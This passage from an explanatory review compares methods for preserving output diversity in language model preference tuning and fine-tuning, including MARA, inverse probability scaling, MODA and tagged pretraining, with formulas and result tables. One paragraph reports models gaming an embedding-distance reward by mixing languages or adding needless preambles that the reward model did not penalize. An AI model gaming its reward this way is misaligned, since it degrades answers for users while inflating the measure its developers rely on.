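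In the printed examples, Soft Preference Learning produced more varied stories than DPO but did not always follow the prompt, which asked for two sentences about a doctor and a close relative. Both of the DPO model's examples feature a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father, and at a temperature of 1.4 one of its stories breaks down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 produced one story about Alanna and her sick mother and another about Emma Hughes and her unconscious sister, but Emma's story has three sentences.

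The team also tested the method on maths problems, where answers can be checked automatically. They trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and gave it 128 attempts at each problem. On hard GSM8K problems, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Extra variety helps when the model's usual approach fails but wastes attempts when that approach works.

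The method also improved calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO worsened the model's calibration. Models trained with a larger α were better calibrated than the model before preference tuning, at similar accuracy.

### Making the good answers equally likely

Raising α flattens the differences between all answers, including bad ones. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, does this only for good answers. It keeps the ordinary penalty and changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and the program picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then gets the reward

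R′(y) = R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

For good answers, the reference probability π_ref(y) cancels out of the ordinary optimum, π_ref(y) · exp(R′(y)/β), so they all end up equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

Suppose A and B both earn a reward of 1 and the reference splits 90/10 between them. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's reward rises by 0.1 · ln 9, or about 0.22, which makes the optimum 50/50.

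MARA makes texts equally likely, though, not ideas. If ten phrasings of the police joke and one phrasing of the gap-year joke pass the threshold, the optimal model produces the police joke ten times out of eleven. Far more long texts than short ones could pass a threshold, so an exactly even target would consist mostly of long texts. The method also does not account for how far an answer exceeds the threshold, so an excellent story becomes no more likely than an acceptable one.

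When the task was to print either 1 or 2, models usually stopped producing one of the numbers after ordinary training, but many MARA runs produced both almost equally often and in the correct format. The chat experiment gave weaker results. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with one reward model and tested it on separate prompts with another. RLOO in the table is an algorithm related to GRPO, and MARA was added to an RLOO-style algorithm with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty.

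| Training | Reward in training | Second reward model | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

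The project's web page describes MARA as a drop-in change that improves diversity without any loss in quality. The second reward model's scores are consistent with the claim about quality. But MARA didn't raise semantic diversity above RLOO's, and every trained version was less semantically diverse than the original model. The forward version produced more distinct kinds of answer than RLOO, by about two standard errors. The test was fair in that none of these diversity measures was part of the training signal. The mixed result is also consistent with the formula, which rewards an unlikely phrasing as readily as an unlikely idea.

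### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

Sinha and colleagues correct for the probabilities of the model being trained rather than those of the reference model. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it.

Suppose A has a probability of 90%, B has 10%, and both earn a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are 1.11 for A and 10 for B. In the simplified model with one adjustable score per outcome, outcome i's score then changes at the rate

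r_i − p_i · Σ r

where p_i is its probability and Σ r is the sum of the unscaled rewards of all outcomes, here 2. A's score changes by 1 − 0.9 · 2 = −0.8 and B's by 1 − 0.1 · 2 = +0.8. Training therefore favours the rarer answer until both reach 50%, where the changes are 0. With unequal rewards, it stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

In practice, the program estimates the probabilities by counting. If 14 of 16 sampled answers are A and 2 are B, each A gets 1.14 and each B gets 8, so each outcome gets 16 in total. The program also sets a minimum for the estimated probability so that a very rare outcome can't dominate an update.

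Counting works for outcomes that can recur exactly, such as a number or a graph. In a group of 16 stories, every text is likely to be unique, so all 16 rewards would be multiplied by the same number, and GRPO would cancel the change when it rescales rewards within the group. To use the method for stories, a developer would need a judge to decide which stories count as the same outcome, much as a judge assigns texts to cells in an archive.

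Proportional targets also work badly with a judge's rewards. Suppose a judge gives each of ten good stories 0.9 and each of 1,000 poor ones 0.3. The good stories have a total reward of 9 and the poor ones 300, so the model would write poor stories 97% of the time. Bradley-Terry rewards cause another problem because adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences unchanged. Rewards of 1.41 and 1 fit the 60/40 raters, and so do rewards of 10.41 and 10, but the first pair gives a 58/42 target and the second 51/49. A reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest avoids both problems.

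The team used that kind of reward to train Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. In one task, the model gets a top view of a small block structure and must propose 3D structures that would look the same from above. A program has a full list of the valid answers and computes the share that the trained model finds. The baselines included ordinary GRPO and FlowRL, another method meant to match probabilities to rewards.

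| Share of valid answers found | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and they can't come from rewording answers, because the program matches structures and ignores wording. But the diversity measure is close to the training signal, since both depend on counting distinct outcomes. The published comparison has no score for Gemma before training, so it doesn't show whether the method added variety or only avoided losing it. Across 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability, the share of causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The table reports the best result, though even the lowest was slightly above GRPO.

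Inverse probability scaling can preserve variety in outcomes without preserving variety in how the model reaches them. In another experiment, two goals on a grid had the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and seven led to the other. GRPO ended up almost always at the goal with more routes. Inverse probability scaling kept reaching both goals, but used only a few of the routes to each. In writing, a comparable model would tell several jokes but word each one in only a few ways.

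MARA and inverse probability scaling can be compared on two drug-design tasks, in which a small model proposes molecules and software scores them. The baseline for both was REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method. The table shows the number of unique molecules that scored above a threshold.

| Task and threshold | REINVENT in the MARA study | MARA | REINVENT in the scaling study | Inverse probability scaling |
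|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

Inverse probability scaling beat its baseline by a much wider margin than MARA beat its own, but its baseline was far weaker. On ALL-AMIDE, the REINVENT baseline found its first 100 good molecules within about 1,430 evaluations in GX-Chen and colleagues' study, but only one in 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' study. The two teams evidently set it up differently, so the large gains on that task are weak evidence for the method. MARA's gains of 4% to 12% are much smaller but more believable. MARA did not clearly increase variety on measures based on the molecules' substructures.

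### Rewarding difference within a group

Other methods sample several answers to a prompt and reward an answer for differing from the rest. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes one such method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which uses DPO to train a model to prefer a rare, high-quality answer over a common, low-quality one. If a model tells the police joke eight times in ten, a good gap-year joke could become the preferred answer and a weak version of the police joke the rejected one. But if the measure of rarity depends on wording, an oddly phrased police joke could also count as rare, even though the idea isn't new.

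DARLING uses reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies an answer's quality by a learned measure of how different it is. Multiplying prevents the model from being rewarded for nonsense, since an answer with zero quality gets zero reward however unusual it is. But a mediocre, unusual answer with a quality of 0.4 and a difference of 0.8 gets the same reward as a very good, ordinary one with a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.4. The learned measure may also miss kinds of difference that weren't marked in its training examples, such as a change of narrator.

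MODA, the method that *Forty Shades of Blue* introduced in September 2026, replaces multiplication with a threshold. It also trains the model to answer under six numbered roles, with an instruction as bare as "You are role 3". For each prompt, the training works as follows:

1. Before training starts, the original model writes five answers and a reward model scores them. The threshold is the lowest score plus a set fraction of the gap between the average and the highest.
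2. During training, the model writes one answer in each role, and the reward model scores all six.
3. An embedding model finds each answer's nearest neighbour among the other five. If the answer passes the threshold, it earns a reward for its distance from that neighbour.
4. The program adds a reward for quality and subtracts penalties for excessive length, for the wrong language and for mentioning the role.
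5. GRPO updates the model with the total.

Using the nearest neighbour stops one unusual answer from raising the whole group's diversity reward. If five roles tell the police joke and one tells the gap-year joke, only the gap-year joke gets much of a diversity reward. The threshold for receiving this reward can be lenient. If the original scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is a half, the threshold is 3.5, so an answer can score below the original model's average of 5 and still earn the diversity reward. The incentive to improve quality therefore has to come from the separate quality reward.

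Users can send a request under several roles when they want variety, or leave the role out when they want a single answer. This suits a chat model that has to answer factual questions as well as write jokes. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades and MODA named 40.

The main comparison used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. The MODA team trained the DivPO and DARLING models itself, using two sets of prompts for DARLING, so the figures are not the published results for those methods. Distance is the average embedding distance between answers. The learned score comes from a separate model that the team trained to predict whether an inference classifier would classify two answers as different.

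| Training | Distance, Infinity-Chat | Distance, four benchmarks | Learned score, four benchmarks | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, MODA's prompts | 0.203 | 0.312 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, its own recipe | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.439 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.453 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.482 | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

MODA's lead is largest on embedding distance, which is close to what it was trained to increase. On the learned score, which is further from the training signal, it barely beats DARLING with the same prompts. Much of DARLING's average comes from one benchmark, which asks for plausible future research papers. DARLING's answers on that benchmark became far more varied, but their quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. MODA's quality score fell by only 0.29 on the same benchmark, but its answers gained almost no variety.

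For Infinity-Chat, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports diversity alongside accuracy on general tests such as GSM8K, which doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers themselves. More than four fifths of the accuracy gain comes from two multiple-choice tests, and the original model scored only 22% on one of them. With reasoning switched on, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, from 75.8% to 76.8%.

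The results with reasoning also suggest that a model's answers can be too varied by this measure. On Infinity-Chat, the distance between MODA's answers rose from 0.136 to 0.909. In the studies of the Artificial Hivemind, the distance was typically about 0.3 between answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, and about 0.9 between answers to unrelated prompts. Some of MODA's answers may therefore no longer have addressed the request, although the comparison is rough because those studies may have used a different embedding model. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in the same setting.

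Models can exploit embedding distance in training, just as a search can exploit a judge's score. Without the language penalty, some models raised their diversity by mixing languages. A GLM model trained with MODA opened its answers with needless preambles, which the reward model didn't penalize, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the preambles raised the score only to 3.30.

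An embedding model can also miss similarities that a reader would notice. The original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book. The six MODA roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

In ablations, the numbered roles alone don't explain the gain, since MODA's embedding distance was 77% higher than that of the original model prompted with the same roles. Training on the diversity reward alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy in the role mode collapsed. Rewarding the sum of quality and diversity, without a threshold, worked only modestly at a low diversity weight and reduced accuracy at high weights.

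### Keeping the variety of the pretraining data

Changes to reward training can't prevent losses that have already happened during supervised fine-tuning, where Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, target that stage. They separate what a model writes about from how it writes:

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

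Here x is the request, y the answer and z a short list of tags, such as a topic, a place and the names of characters. R is how often the model chooses each set of tags, and Q is how it writes once the tags are fixed. Suppose a base model writes romance, horror and comedy equally often, and 90% of the stories in the fine-tuning data are romances. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to write better stories and also to make 90% of them romances. The team wants it to learn only the first lesson, so it changes the data at both stages of training:

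1. During pretraining, each passage follows a list of tags that describe it, which another language model has written. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
2. During fine-tuning, tags stand between the request and the answer. The model trains on the answer but, with rare exceptions to keep the format stable, not on the tags.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. The software removes the tags.

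The team trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch, then fine-tuned them on the supervised data from Tülu 3. For each story beginning with "Once upon a time", a judge labelled eight features, such as the genre, the location and the main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of those labels.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
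| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Training with tags, none written at use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The tags prevented about 85% of the loss in the largest model, the figure Springer and colleagues emphasise, and 73% and 56% in the smaller models. The last row shows that the variety comes from the tags, because when the model skips them, its stories are about as uniform as after ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore works somewhat like the prompting remedies, except that the model varies its own prompt and the user can type a plain request.

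One model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the training tags, labelled the finished stories and judged their quality. Some of the tags, such as places and names, also overlap with the features in the diversity score. The results on three sets of chat prompts are more independent because the team measured the diversity of those answers with embeddings. The models with tags again gave more diverse answers overall. Average accuracy on nine standard tests stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every size.

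According to the judge, the models with tags wrote more varied stories at a given level of quality, but the printed examples are less reassuring. The ordinary model writes about a girl called Alice with "a heart as vast as the ocean". A model with tags selected Baghdad and the name Mir Hussein, then introduced a young woman named Amira and called the characters Mir Hussein and Abbey. Models this small write weak stories anyway, so the examples don't show how the method would affect a capable model.

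A more controlled experiment supports the explanation. The team fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, or 8, 12 or 23 narrator personas. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied stories produced more varied output. With tags, the variety of the output depended much less on the number of topics and hardly at all on the number of personas.

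The team also found that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely, so they may also reproduce more of its limited variety. Asking for several stories in one conversation reduced the gap but did not close it.

Few developers can repeat pretraining to add tags. When the team applied only the tagged fine-tuning to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, its stories had an entropy of 7.06, compared with 6.64 after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.67 with the full method. The team concludes that fine-tuning alone can't recover the effect, but in this test it achieved about 40% of the full method's gain in entropy.
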